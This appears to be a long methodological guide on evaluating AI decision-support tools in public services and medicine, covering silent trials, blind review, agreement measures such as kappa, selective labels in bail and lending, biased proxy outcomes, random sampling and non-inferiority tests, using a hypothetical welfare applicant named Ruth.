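The last column is the most reliable result, because it comes from counting what the tool did with real referrals, and a radiology department can use it to estimate how much urgent work to expect. Accuracy is less certain, because nobody checked which of the 13,802 patients had cancer. Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% did and estimated a specificity of 79.1%. If the true share were 0.5% or 2%, the specificity would barely change, but the share of prioritised patients who have cancer, which they put at 4.4%, would be about 2% or 9% respectively.

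The past cancers were also easier than average to find, since the team included only X-rays on which the original report had noted an abnormality. The 95.9% therefore doesn't show that the tool catches cancers radiologists miss. Some of the authors work for the tool's maker, and some for the company whose platform ran it.

### Blind review of finished cases

A team that can't wait for live cases can have experts review finished ones, as long as the experts can't see the tool's answers or can't tell which answers are the tool's. An early example is the evaluation of MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that used several hundred if-then rules to recommend antibiotics. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu and colleagues (1979) collected ten treatment plans for each of ten meningitis cases. One plan came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had actually received, and the other eight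 came from five Stanford specialists, a doctor training in infectious diseases, a junior doctor and a medical student.

Eight specialists from other institutions then rated every plan without knowing who had written it, so that bias for or against computers would not affect their ratings. The eight specialists judged 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the individual Stanford specialists.

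Each author's plans received 80 ratings. MYCIN's got 52 favourable ones, only two more than the best specialist's. More surprisingly, the experts often rejected each other's plans. If the testers had scored MYCIN against one specialist's answers, the result would have depended heavily on which specialist they chose.

The council could use the same method for Ruth's application. A senior caseworker would read Ruth's file with two unsigned recommendations, one from the tool and one from a colleague, and say which she would accept. If the tool always uses the same stock phrases, someone would first have to rewrite both recommendations in a common format so that the caseworker doesn't recognise the tool's. Amsterdam used another form of blind checking for welfare applications, in re-investigations that had no consequences for the applicants.

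### What Canadian visa officers see

In a daily check during Canada's visitor-visa pilot, officers judged 10% of the automatically approved applications without knowing they had been approved. This worked like a small silent trial inside a live service. But Canada's immigration department (IRCC) has several tools, and what is true of one may not apply to the others. In its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the department complains that journalists and academics have misreported how it uses them.

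Three easily confused sets of documents cover different tools. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analyses IRCC's impact assessment of its system for visitor visa applications from abroad. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for in-Canada work permits covers two tools for people already in the country. The House of Commons immigration committee examined Chinook, a spreadsheet program that displays application details but does not approve applicants.

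| | Visitor visas from abroad | Work permits inside Canada | Chinook |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Officers' rules and rules learned from past files | Officers' rules only | Gathers file details in a spreadsheet |
| Can it approve eligibility? | Yes, in routine cases | Yes, in routine cases | No |
| What officers see | Neither the rules nor the system's analysis | The sorting result, next to key facts from the file | File details, sometimes with risk indicators |
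| How the department checks it | Full human review of some automatic approvals | Comparison of officers' approvals with the tool's | Less rigorously, in the committee's view |

For visitor visas, the department tries to hide the system's analysis from officers in everyday work as well as in the quality check, but officers can still infer some of it. An officer who receives a file only for a security check can tell that the applicant's eligibility has already been approved. An officer who receives one difficult file after another may guess how the system has sorted them.

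The blind check also covers only one kind of error, because it samples only applications that the system approved. It can find people whom an officer would have refused, but not straightforward applicants whom the system wrongly treated as complex and who therefore waited longer. Nalbandian reports that the department also tracks misconduct by visitors after they arrive, but this provides outcomes only for people it admitted. Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have gone home on time.

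The 99% agreement between officers and the system up to February 2020 may cover several versions of the model. According to Das and colleagues, the National Research Council endorsed retraining the models every three months. If the department followed that schedule, a newer version could agree with officers less often without lowering the average much. The department's 2022 briefing confirms that officers still fully review "a certain percentage" of automatic approvals, but it does not state the percentage, the rate of agreement, or whether the system's outputs are hidden from those officers.

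With the work-permit tools, by contrast, officers receive a spreadsheet showing the sorting result for each application. The department trains them not to let the result influence their decisions, and their manual explains that the groups are administrative and carry no guidance about risk. These precautions are sensible, but the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' experiment had also received training, and flawed advice still seems to have lowered their scores.

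IRCC also monitors whether officers approve the same work-permit applicants as the tools do, and claims that this "ensures that biases have not been introduced by the tools". The check cannot ensure this. The department does not state that the sorting result is hidden from officers when they make these decisions, and if they see it, the tool may have caused some of the agreement. Even officers who did not see it could share a bias with the tool, since its rules came from the department's staff. For a stronger check, the department could remove the sorting result from the spreadsheet for a random sample of applications and have officers decide eligibility from scratch.

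Critics worry mainly about flags that officers can see. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, argues that officers look for reasons to refuse once a file has been flagged as high-risk. She points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary-resident application. The department replies that its tools do not make or alter decisions.

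The risk indicators the parliamentary committee described are part of Chinook, so the blind check on the visitor-visa system cannot address her concern. In 2021 officers refused 42% of the visitor-visa applications they handled with Chinook, compared with an average of 26%. The committee warns against reading too much into the gap, because officers used Chinook only for applications from abroad, while the average included applications from people already in Canada. To find out whether the indicators change decisions, the department could ask officers to decide comparable files with and without them.

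### What a silent trial cannot show

A silent trial cannot show how a tool would affect decisions or their outcomes, because decision-makers act as they would have without it. Joshi and colleagues argue that an AI tool in medicine is a kind of treatment. It helps patients only if it changes what doctors do and the change benefits the patients.

The trainees in Tonekaboni and colleagues' study provide limited evidence of the first effect, because they record a judgement before and after seeing the model's estimate. But they are not responsible for the child's care. A doctor deciding at three in the morning whether to call a surgeon might rely on the model more than the trainees do, or might ignore it. Her reliance may also grow after months of correct warnings.

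The right answer may also be unknown for some cases. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting structural heart disease from electrocardiograms, which are cheap recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors can confirm the disease only with an expensive heart ultrasound, so the answer is known only for patients whose doctor ordered one. A silent trial on those patients would not show how well the model works for everyone else, who may be the people the model was meant to find. The council will have the same problem if it investigates only applications that already look suspicious to a caseworker.

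A silent trial's log does not show how caseworkers will respond to the tool's flags. In the council's trial, the tool made 60 correct flags and 60 mistaken ones. Suppose two councils get that result and both switch the tool on. In one, caseworkers respond to a flag by asking for another bank statement, and Ruth and the other 59 eligible applicants get their money a little late. In the other, caseworkers are behind with their work and refuse most of the people the tool flags.

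## Human decisions as the standard of correctness

When the council finishes its silent trial, it will probably report how often the tool and the caseworkers reached the same result. Caseworkers make mistakes, so a high rate of agreement would not be enough to show that the tool decides applications well. That conclusion also depends on experienced caseworkers deciding them well.

### What an agreement rate can hide

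Suppose caseworkers are right about 90% of applications, and the only possible answers are "eligible" and "ineligible". A perfect tool would agree with them 90% of the time, because it would disagree whenever they were wrong. A tool that was also right 90% of the time, but made its mistakes independently of theirs, would agree with them 82% of the time. Both would be right in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong in 1% (0.1 × 0.1), where their answers would match because there are only two options. A tool that copied every caseworker decision, including the mistakes, would agree with them 100% of the time.

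| Tool | Correct decisions | Agreement with caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| As accurate as caseworkers, with independent mistakes | 90% | 82% |
| Copies caseworkers exactly | 90% | 100% |
| Repeats all their mistakes and adds as many of its own | 80% | 90% |

A council that chose the tool with the highest agreement would buy the copy and reject the perfect one. It also couldn't tell the perfect tool from the worst one in the table, since both score 90%. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it doesn't solve this problem because it still compares the tool with the same fallible caseworkers.

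The UK government's Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for public services, points out in *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) that no tool can score better than a human if testers define the human answer as 100% correct. Every disagreement then counts against the tool, even when the tool was right.

### How far professionals disagree

The 90% figure is hypothetical, and few organisations could supply the real one. The Incubator admits that the public sector doesn't generally measure the quality of its work well. Disagreement between staff gives a rough lower limit on their error rate. If two caseworkers decide the same applications and differ on 20% of them, at least one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 10%. The true rate may be higher, because they can also make the same mistake.

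Professionals often disagree a good deal, as the specialists in the MYCIN study did. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) cites research that finds diagnostic errors in 10 to 20% of radiologists' cases. Radiologists estimating a child's bone age from a hand X-ray differ from each other, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on seeing the same image again.

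Judges, too, differ in how often they release similar defendants. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied New York City judges deciding whether defendants should await trial at home or in jail. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so different judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the strictest fifth released 22.3 percentage points fewer. For at least 22 in every 100 defendants, release therefore depended on which group of judges heard the case. This doesn't prove that any judge misjudged the risk, since two judges may agree on how dangerous a defendant is but differ over how much danger to accept.

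Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what a judge would decide from the recorded facts of a case. When they simulated releasing defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of release, the results were considerably better than the judges' own. This is probably because the model left out things that had swayed a judge on the day, such as mood or the defendant's appearance. A tool that learns from human decisions can therefore be better than the people it learned from, as long as they don't tend to make the same mistakes.

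### Four possible standards

The decision on file is only one of the answers the council could treat as correct. Others are better, but they cost more and have their own faults.

| Reference standard | In Ruth's case | Cost | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's past decision | The caseworker's decision on file | Almost nothing | Contains that person's mistakes and habits |
| A panel's consensus | Three caseworkers read her file and agree on an answer | Several people's time for each case | Members may share a mistake |
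| A more thorough re-investigation | An investigator interviews her and checks a year of bank statements | Hours or days for each case, and an intrusion for Ruth | Covers few cases, and investigators still have to interpret the rules |
| The later outcome | Her tax return shows what she really earned | Months or years of waiting | May be missing, altered by the decision, or a measure of something else |

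A panel helps with mistakes that its members make independently, but not with mistakes they share. If three caseworkers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 97% of the time. If 8 of each caseworker's 10 mistakes per 100 cases come from a vague rule that all three misread in the same way, the majority is right only about 92% of the time, barely better than one caseworker. Testers may also be tempted to drop the cases on which the panel can't agree, which makes the test easier than the real work.

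Re-investigation avoids the limits of the file because the investigator collects new evidence. Amsterdam used it to label welfare applications, and it suits questions like Ruth's, which have a factual answer. It helps less when experts disagree about the right answer. For written outputs such as summaries, the standard is usually a person's grade, and graders also disagree.

### A hospital tests five tools

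For 11 months in 2019, Lebovitz and colleagues observed managers in the radiology department of a large American hospital as they decided whether to adopt five AI tools. Most of the managers also worked as radiologists. They first looked at the accuracy the developers reported, which was high, and at the labels used to measure it, which developers call the "ground truth". At this stage they mainly wanted to know how experienced the labellers were.

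The managers then tested each tool inside the hospital, against labels of their own:

| Tool | Developer's standard | Hospital's standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines brain tumours | Experts' outlines, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist's outlines | Went ahead |
| Estimates bone age | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists | Went ahead |
| Sorts chest X-rays by urgency | Diagnoses from four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists | Went ahead |
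| Finds cancer on mammograms | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's judgement | Future unclear |
| Classifies lumps on breast ultrasound | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist's judgement, with some biopsies and follow-ups | Future unclear |

None of the tools met expectations. The managers looked for faults in the tools and ended up doubting the labels. One manager said, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!" When they projected one of their own tumour outlines on a screen, they found it patchy and discovered that each of them would have drawn it differently. Several accepted methods of outlining exist, and they give different results. For the mammogram tool, the labellers had worked without the patient's earlier images so that they would have the same information as the tool. Radiologists regard working without those images as malpractice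 in ordinary practice.

The two breast-cancer tools show how a weak standard can make a test unreliable. A biopsy can confirm whether a lump is cancer, but biopsies are expensive and doctors don't take one from every patient. The hospital therefore relied mostly on one radiologist's opinion, even for the mammogram tool, whose developers had used biopsies. If that tool found a cancer that the radiologist had missed, the pilot would have counted it as a false positive. A manager said afterwards that both the model and the radiologist had often been wrong. The hospital also followed patients for only three months, although it can take a year or more to discover that a patient declared healthy had cancer.

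The managers had different reasons for going ahead with the other three. They thought the current method of measuring tumours was so poor that, as one of them put it, "almost anything would be an improvement". That was a reason to keep exploring the tool, but it wasn't evidence that the tool was better, because comparing it with unreliable measurements couldn't show which was more accurate. They had a stronger case for the chest X-ray tool, which only changed the order of the queue. Radiologists would still read every image, so a false alarm would add some waiting time. The remaining danger was that the tool would put an urgent case near the back.

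### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Real outcomes can't always settle whose judgement to trust, because the human decision often determines whether there is an outcome to see. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court will learn whether he comes back and whether the police arrest him again, but if the judge detains him, nobody will learn whether he would have reoffended. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions select which cases have a known answer.

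Testers who score a tool only on released defendants leave out the people whom judges thought most dangerous. They could assume that a detained defendant would have behaved like a released one with the same age, charge and record, but the judge may have seen something that the records omit. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, judges detain every young man with a gang tattoo. None of the released young men then has one, and their good behaviour makes the detained men look safer than they are.

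*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) avoids this guess with a method called contraction. The method starts with the most lenient decision-makers, who release the most people and so leave the fewest outcomes unknown. The tool then picks further people to detain from among those released, riskiest first, until its release rate matches that of a stricter decision-maker. It never releases anyone the lenient group detained, so every outcome the comparison needs is on record.

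In New York, the second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, which cut missed court dates by 9.9%. Jailing the same number of extra defendants, but selecting them with Kleinberg and colleagues' model, would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. With the model, jailing only 2.8 percentage points more defendants would have achieved the judges' 9.9% reduction.

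Contraction works only if the judges see similar defendants. The comparison would also be unfair if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangers that the records omit, since the model starts from their decisions. If they were, a model trained only on people they had released should make predictions that are too optimistic about people released by stricter judges. Kleinberg and colleagues trained such a model and found that it predicted quite accurately how those people would behave.

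Jailing extra people is only half of what a court might want from a tool. To estimate the effect of also releasing people whom judges had detained, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in the missing outcomes from similar released defendants. In the journal version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) put the possible gain at up to 24.7% less crime with the same number in jail, or up to 41.9% fewer people in jail with no more crime. ("Crime" in the New York data means missing a court date, which is the only risk that state law lets judges consider.)

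The working paper tests how much these results depend on the filled-in outcomes. The worst case assumes that every defendant whom the most lenient judges detained would have missed court if released. Even then, about 58% of the crime reduction and 44% of the jail reduction would remain. That is very roughly 14% less crime or 19% fewer people in jail. Much of the gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes are therefore known. These results come from simulations in which judges always follow the model, which real judges might not do.

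The terms of a decision can also change the outcome observed afterwards. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a defendant who has paid bail has a financial reason to appear for trial. His appearance doesn't show that he would have come back without paying bail.

### Testing people with and without the tool

Newer work compares people who have a tool with people who don't. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues with an example from his time advising a lender. When loan officers refused applicants, the lender couldn't observe whether those applicants would have repaid. A randomised trial can still measure exactly, apart from chance variation, how the officers' mistakes change when they see a tool's advice.

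Suppose the lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to officers without the tool and 1,000 to officers with it. The officers without it approve 600 loans, and 60 of those borrowers default. The officers with it approve 650, and 55 default. Because the assignment was random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would default if they got a loan. The officers with the tool lent to 5 fewer of these people, so they must have refused about 5 more. They also refused 50 fewer applicants overall, so they must have refused about 55 fewer who would have repaid. The lender can work out these differences without knowing how many people in each group would default.

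The missing outcomes for refused applicants don't cancel out when the lender wants to know how the tool would do alone. If officers refused 100 people whom the tool would have approved, all 100 might have defaulted or all might have repaid, so the tool's record could be anything from much worse than the officers' to much better. The trial can narrow that range, because the other group of officers would have given loans to some of those people, but it can't eliminate it.

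An exact answer for the tool alone requires further assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets one by assuming that the recorded facts account for whose outcomes are known, and that every kind of person had some chance of having a known outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) objects to the second assumption because some offenders are never eligible for bail. It instead treats the human prediction as the true answer where experts consistently decide a type of case the same way. That may be sensible for training a tool, but a test that does this assumes people are right when they agree, which is what the tester wanted to find out.

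Ruth's eligibility depends on her income and rent, which an investigator can establish even if her caseworker refused her. The council could therefore investigate a random sample of refusals to fill in the missing answers, without paying anyone who wasn't entitled. A court could fill in its missing answers only by releasing people whom its judges thought dangerous.

### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

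Outcome data may be complete and still record the wrong outcome. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

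A tester who compared this tool's predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong, because it predicted cost well. The researchers found the fault only when they compared its scores with direct signs of illness. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of guidelines for describing medical data, now uses cost as a proxy for need as an example of a derived label, and asks for a warning wherever such proxies carry a high risk of bias. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains why testers miss these faults. If two groups have different recorded outcomes, the records alone can't show whether the groups really differ or the labels are biased. The paper suggests comparing the outcome with another measure of health, or examining some of the records more closely.

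Other outcomes are accurate but cover only part of what a decision is for. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because the law asks judges for a narrow prediction. They warned against treating sentencing the same way, since a sentence also reflects retribution, deterrence and the offender's remorse, so a better forecast of reoffending doesn't make for a better sentence. Even for bail, they worried that judges might be weighing dangers that their model left out. They found that using a model trained only to predict missed court dates would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1%.

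For some decisions, people don't agree on what counts as a good outcome. *Artificial or intelligent?*, a paper on selecting medical students and doctors, describes the "criterion problem", the lack of consensus about what makes a good doctor. Researchers have often used supervisors' ratings instead, so the standard is still human opinion. An employer that tests a hiring tool against managers' ratings of past recruits has much the same problem, and it has no ratings for the people it turned away.

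### Comparing the tool with present practice

Even so, the tool should only have to beat the council's current caseworkers, not deliver perfect justice. If the council rejects it, Ruth's application will go to the same caseworkers as last year, with their habits and their backlog. The Incubator for AI takes this view when it proposes borrowing non-inferiority tests from medicine, which check whether a new process is at least nearly as good as the old one. It also asks whether the tool should be compared with an expert or an average worker. For the council, that depends on who would decide the cases without the tool.

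Kleinberg and colleagues likewise distinguish predicting well from improving decisions. Their model's AUC was only 0.707, which by itself doesn't show whether a court should use it. Even a weak model could improve on judges who released people at random, while a very accurate one couldn't improve on judges who already ranked defendants perfectly.

The reply is right about what the council should compare, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether the tool is better than the caseworkers. To learn that, the council has to score both against a separate standard. Suppose the tool and the caseworkers agreed on 850 of 1,000 applications. In each of the other 150, one of them must be right and the other wrong, so investigators need to examine only those. If the tool was right in 80 and the caseworkers in 70, the tool made 10 fewer mistakes overall, however many of the 850 both got wrong.

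A small advantage like that could easily be due to chance. The tool could also make fewer mistakes overall but more for one group, such as the self-employed. The council may also have other options, such as rewriting the income question on the form, which might prevent more mistakes than either the tool or the present process.

Some of the 850 agreed cases also need checking. If investigators checked a random 100 of them and found 8 wrong, the council could estimate that the tool and the caseworkers had made the same mistake in about 68 of the 850. The tool would then have made about 138 mistakes in total and the caseworkers about 148. Those 68 or so applicants would have received the wrong decision from either one.

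## Measuring agreement between the tool and people

The agreement rate has another fault. When flags are rare, it can be the same for a tool that finds half the cases people flagged and a tool that finds none. For example, the council's caseworkers flag 70 of 1,000 applications as probably ineligible. Two rival tools process the same files, and the caseworkers cannot see the outputs. Tool A also flags 70 applications, but only 35 of them are among the caseworkers' 70. Tool B flags none. Both tools agree with the caseworkers on 930 applications, so both have an agreement rate of 93%.

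| | Both flag | Only caseworkers flag | Only the tool flags | Neither flags | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 35 | 35 | 35 | 895 | 93% |
| Tool B | 0 | 70 | 0 | 930 | 93% |

Tool B does nothing at all, yet it agrees with the caseworkers as often as tool A does.

### Correcting for chance

Kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures how much better the agreement is than chance would produce:

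kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement rate. Pe is the agreement rate we would expect if the caseworkers and the tool each flagged their usual share of applications but picked them at random.

For tool A, the chance that both would flag an application is 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049, and the chance that both would leave it alone is 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649. Adding these gives a Pe of 0.8698. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698), or 0.0602 / 0.1302, which is about 0.46, a little under halfway from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

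Tool B leaves every application alone, so chance agreement is 0.07 × 0 + 0.93 × 1 = 0.93. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

Even with 1,000 applications, tool A's kappa of 0.46 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.57. On a popular scale from 1977, 0.46 counts as "moderate", but James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that not all researchers accept such thresholds. James recommends reporting the interval and interpreting the score in relation to the task.

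Kappa also depends heavily on how common each answer is. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare invented sets of 100 cases in which two people always agree on 90:

| Both say yes | They disagree | Both say no | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.74 |

When almost every case gets the same answer, chance agreement is high, so a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. Kappa can also be higher when two people say yes at different rates. In one comparison, two people agree on 60 of 100 cases. If each says yes to 60 cases, kappa is 0.17, but if one says yes to 60 and the other to only 30, it rises to 0.26. A tool could therefore get a higher kappa by flagging far more or far fewer people than caseworkers do.

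Statisticians have proposed replacements for kappa that are steadier when one answer is much more common than the others. Kilem Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, while Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer a statistic that Bangdiwala devised. In the council's case, though, both have the problem that kappa solved, because they score tool B, which flags nobody, slightly higher than tool A. AC1 is 0.920 for tool A and 0.925 for tool B, and Bangdiwala's statistic is 0.922 and 0.930.

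Researchers do switch measures when kappa looks too low. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about harm from AI, two people checked a language model's work, and kappa was 0.000 for some tasks because one of them had given the same answer every time. The study treats these zeros as a quirk of kappa and relies on AC1 and raw agreement, which were high. That person may well have been right every time, but someone who gave the same answer without reading anything could have produced the same figures.

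Gwet objects that kappa's correction treats every judgement as if it were a guess. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve on any measure when the cases are nearly all alike. Their reply fits the council's situation, because if 93% of applications are straightforward, agreement on those is weak evidence that the tool can pick out the rest.

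The simplest remedy is to report agreement on flags and on non-flags separately. Agreement on flags is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from the tool and the people. For tool A that is 70 out of 140, or 50%, and for tool B it is 0%. Both tools score about 96% on non-flags. A manager can understand these figures without knowing statistics, especially if the four counts appear beside them.

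When a tool assigns grades, such as low, medium and high risk, weighted kappa gives partial credit if the tool and the person are only one grade apart. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, can also be used with more than two people and when some answers are missing.

### How well people agree with each other

Whether a kappa of 0.46 is poor depends on how well two caseworkers agree with each other. Suppose a second caseworker reads the same 1,000 files without seeing the first caseworker's decisions, and flags 70. If the first caseworker also flagged 35 of those, their kappa is 0.46 too, and tool A agrees with the first caseworker as well as a colleague does. If the first caseworker also flagged 60 of them, their kappa is about 0.85, and tool A agrees with the first caseworker much less than a colleague does.

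The council has to get both figures from the same files. A kappa of 0.85 from last year's training exercise might come from easier files, or from a set with more ineligible applicants, and either could raise kappa without anyone being more skilful. The caseworkers should also record their answers before they discuss them, since people who have talked a case over tend to agree.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts at random for each. The three researchers, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models then answered the questions using the same written instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The models also tended to disagree with each other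 on the same texts that the researchers disagreed on.

The researchers didn't discuss hard cases beforehand, because the models could not have taken part. This kept the comparison fair, but it probably left the researchers agreeing with each other less than colleagues who train together. They had also drafted the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, though their main findings held for three studies where they used the original instructions instead. Equal agreement also doesn't prove equal accuracy, because the human judgements used as the standard can be wrong.

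Testers can accidentally favour a tool by comparing it with a panel's settled answers while comparing people only with each other. Settling differences removes some individual mistakes, so the panel's answer is usually easier to match than one person's. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how language-technology papers report on the people who label their data, two people gave exactly the same answer 79.2% of the time, and the best of six language models matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time. But when the researchers compared one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with individual people's answers from before the differences were settled, exact agreement was 74.8%. Krippendorff's alpha was still slightly higher for the model (0.602) than for people (0.585), so which came out ahead depended on the measure.

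A fairer method is to leave out one person at a time and compare how closely the tool and that person each agree with the remaining people. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) warns that this test is unreliable when people agree little with each other.

That warning applies to some benefits decisions. According to *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, a review of 23 studies from 12 countries found that experts' judgements of how much a person can work had only low to fair reproducibility. In *Functional Interviewing Was Associated With Improved Agreement Among Expert Psychiatrists*, psychiatrists rated benefit claimants' capacity to work as a percentage. The typical error in one psychiatrist's rating was 28.1 percentage points after interviews that covered work poorly and 20.6 after interviews that covered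 it well. If the errors follow a bell curve, two psychiatrists rating the same claimant would differ by about 32 points on average after the first kind of interview and 23 after the second.

The psychiatrists who asked more about work also rated claimants as more able to work, at 63% on average compared with 46% in the other group. In both groups, only about 40% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between claimants. A tool that copied one of these psychiatrists perfectly would still disagree sharply with another. An organisation would do better to improve the interviews before testing a tool on such decisions.

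It also has to decide how many people should judge each case. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated thousands of ways to divide a budget between more cases and more people per case. They conclude that the usual one to five people is often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. But their data came mostly from subjective questions, such as whether a comment is offensive. They also found that adding cases generally helps more than adding people if testers only want to compare a tool with the majority's answer. For a question like Ruth's, which has a factual answer, two or three caseworkers and a larger set of files would probably be a better use of the money.

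### The cases nobody flagged

Caseworkers can judge every file in a silent trial. Investigations cost more, so organisations are tempted to investigate only the flagged applications, which doesn't show how many ineligible applications the tool missed. If a tool flags 100 of 1,000 applications and investigators confirm that 60 are ineligible, its precision is 60%, which a manager might find acceptable. But if 5% of the 900 unflagged applications are also ineligible, the tool has missed 45. It has then found 60 of 105 ineligible applications, a recall of 57%.

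Reviewers would have to open unflagged files to find that figure. With the same 60 confirmed flags, recall would be 87% if 1% of the unflagged applications were ineligible, and 40% if 10% were.

The council doesn't have to investigate every unflagged file. In a year with 10,000 applications and the same rates, there would be 600 confirmed flags and 9,000 unflagged files. If investigators checked 300 of the unflagged files at random and found 15 ineligible, the estimated share of ineligible files among them would again be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8% to 8.1%. Recall would then be between 45% and 70%. Even this wide range is enough to reject a claim by the supplier that the tool catches nearly every ineligible applicant.

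Investigators should receive flagged and unflagged files in one pile without knowing which are which, as DWP's staff do with requests for advances. Otherwise they may search the flagged files harder and find more wrong with them. The extra checks need not delay payments much. DWP reports that when staff approve an advance that the model had flagged, the typical payment arrives one day later than an automatic one.

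In its *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority recommended using a random sample alongside fraud-detection algorithms in many cases. It gives the example of an imaginary travel insurer that uses an algorithm to select claims for investigation, and 95% of the selected claims come from people of one nationality. In a random sample of claims, people of that nationality make up only 15% of those found to have committed fraud. The insurer would then have reason to suspect that its algorithm was concentrating on the wrong people.

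Without a random sample, the insurer might never find out, because investigators find fraud among the people the algorithm flags, and the algorithm then learns from those findings and flags the same people again. A random sample also turns up kinds of fraud that are new to the algorithm. The authority accepts that the checks themselves can be intrusive and says that using a random sample does not by itself justify searching someone's home.

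### A random sample before the pilot

Vethman, Schaaphok and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sample as a Pre-pilot Evaluation of Benefits and Risks*, propose that public bodies draw a random sample before they consider a pilot. In their hypothetical example, a welfare office picks 100 recipients at random and inspectors investigate all of them in the usual way. The office then checks which of the 100 the tool would have flagged, and asks other inspectors, who shouldn't know what the investigations found, which ones they would have chosen. The tool's outputs affect nobody because the people investigated are chosen at random.

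They make six arguments for this step:

1. It produces better data than old files, in which hunches and tip-offs decided whom anyone investigated. The office can also check its assumptions, such as how common fraud really is.
2. It supplies the figures for a fairness check, because suspicion did not determine who was in the sample.
3. It gives one benchmark for the tool, the inspectors' own choices and any other option.
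4. It makes managers question what they asked the tool to predict. For instance, the office may be counting deliberate fraud and honest confusion about the rules as the same thing.
5. It helps staff discuss what the tool can't do, including staff who assume that a computer must be objective.
6. It lets the office find problems before the tool's recommendations affect anyone.

The benchmark is probably the strongest of these arguments. A silent trial shows only where the tool and the caseworkers differ, so the office needs the investigations to learn which was right and whether either does better than choosing people at random. The office can discuss its aims and the tool's limits without a sample, but real results make that discussion harder to avoid.

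The researchers acknowledge that the safety argument depends on random investigations harming people less than those based on suspicion. Someone picked at random may still feel accused and may not believe the choice was random. Inspectors may also resent random cases and examine them less thoroughly, which would make the sample less reliable. An office could reduce that risk by mixing random cases in with ordinary ones.

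A sample of 100 is also too small to measure recall. If 10% of recipients are breaking the rules, the sample will contain about 10 of them. If the tool would have flagged 6 of those, its estimated recall is 60%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. To estimate recall to within about 10 points, the office would need roughly 90 people who were breaking the rules, which would take about 900 investigations. The smaller sample can still show how common rule-breaking is, to within about 6 points, and it may reveal that a tool flags mostly the wrong people.

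### Showing that a tool is not much worse

The council can use investigated cases to test whether the tool makes more mistakes than its caseworkers. A common error is to compare them on a few hundred cases, find no statistically significant difference, and conclude that they are equally good. Suppose the tool and the caseworkers each decide a separate set of 200 applications and each get 10% wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rates runs from about 6 percentage points lower for the tool to 6 points higher, so there could easily be a real difference that the comparison failed to detect.

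In a non-inferiority test, the council must show that the tool's error rate is not much higher than the caseworkers'. Before the test, the council sets a margin, the largest increase in the error rate it would tolerate. It then calculates the confidence interval for the tool's error rate minus the caseworkers'. The tool passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

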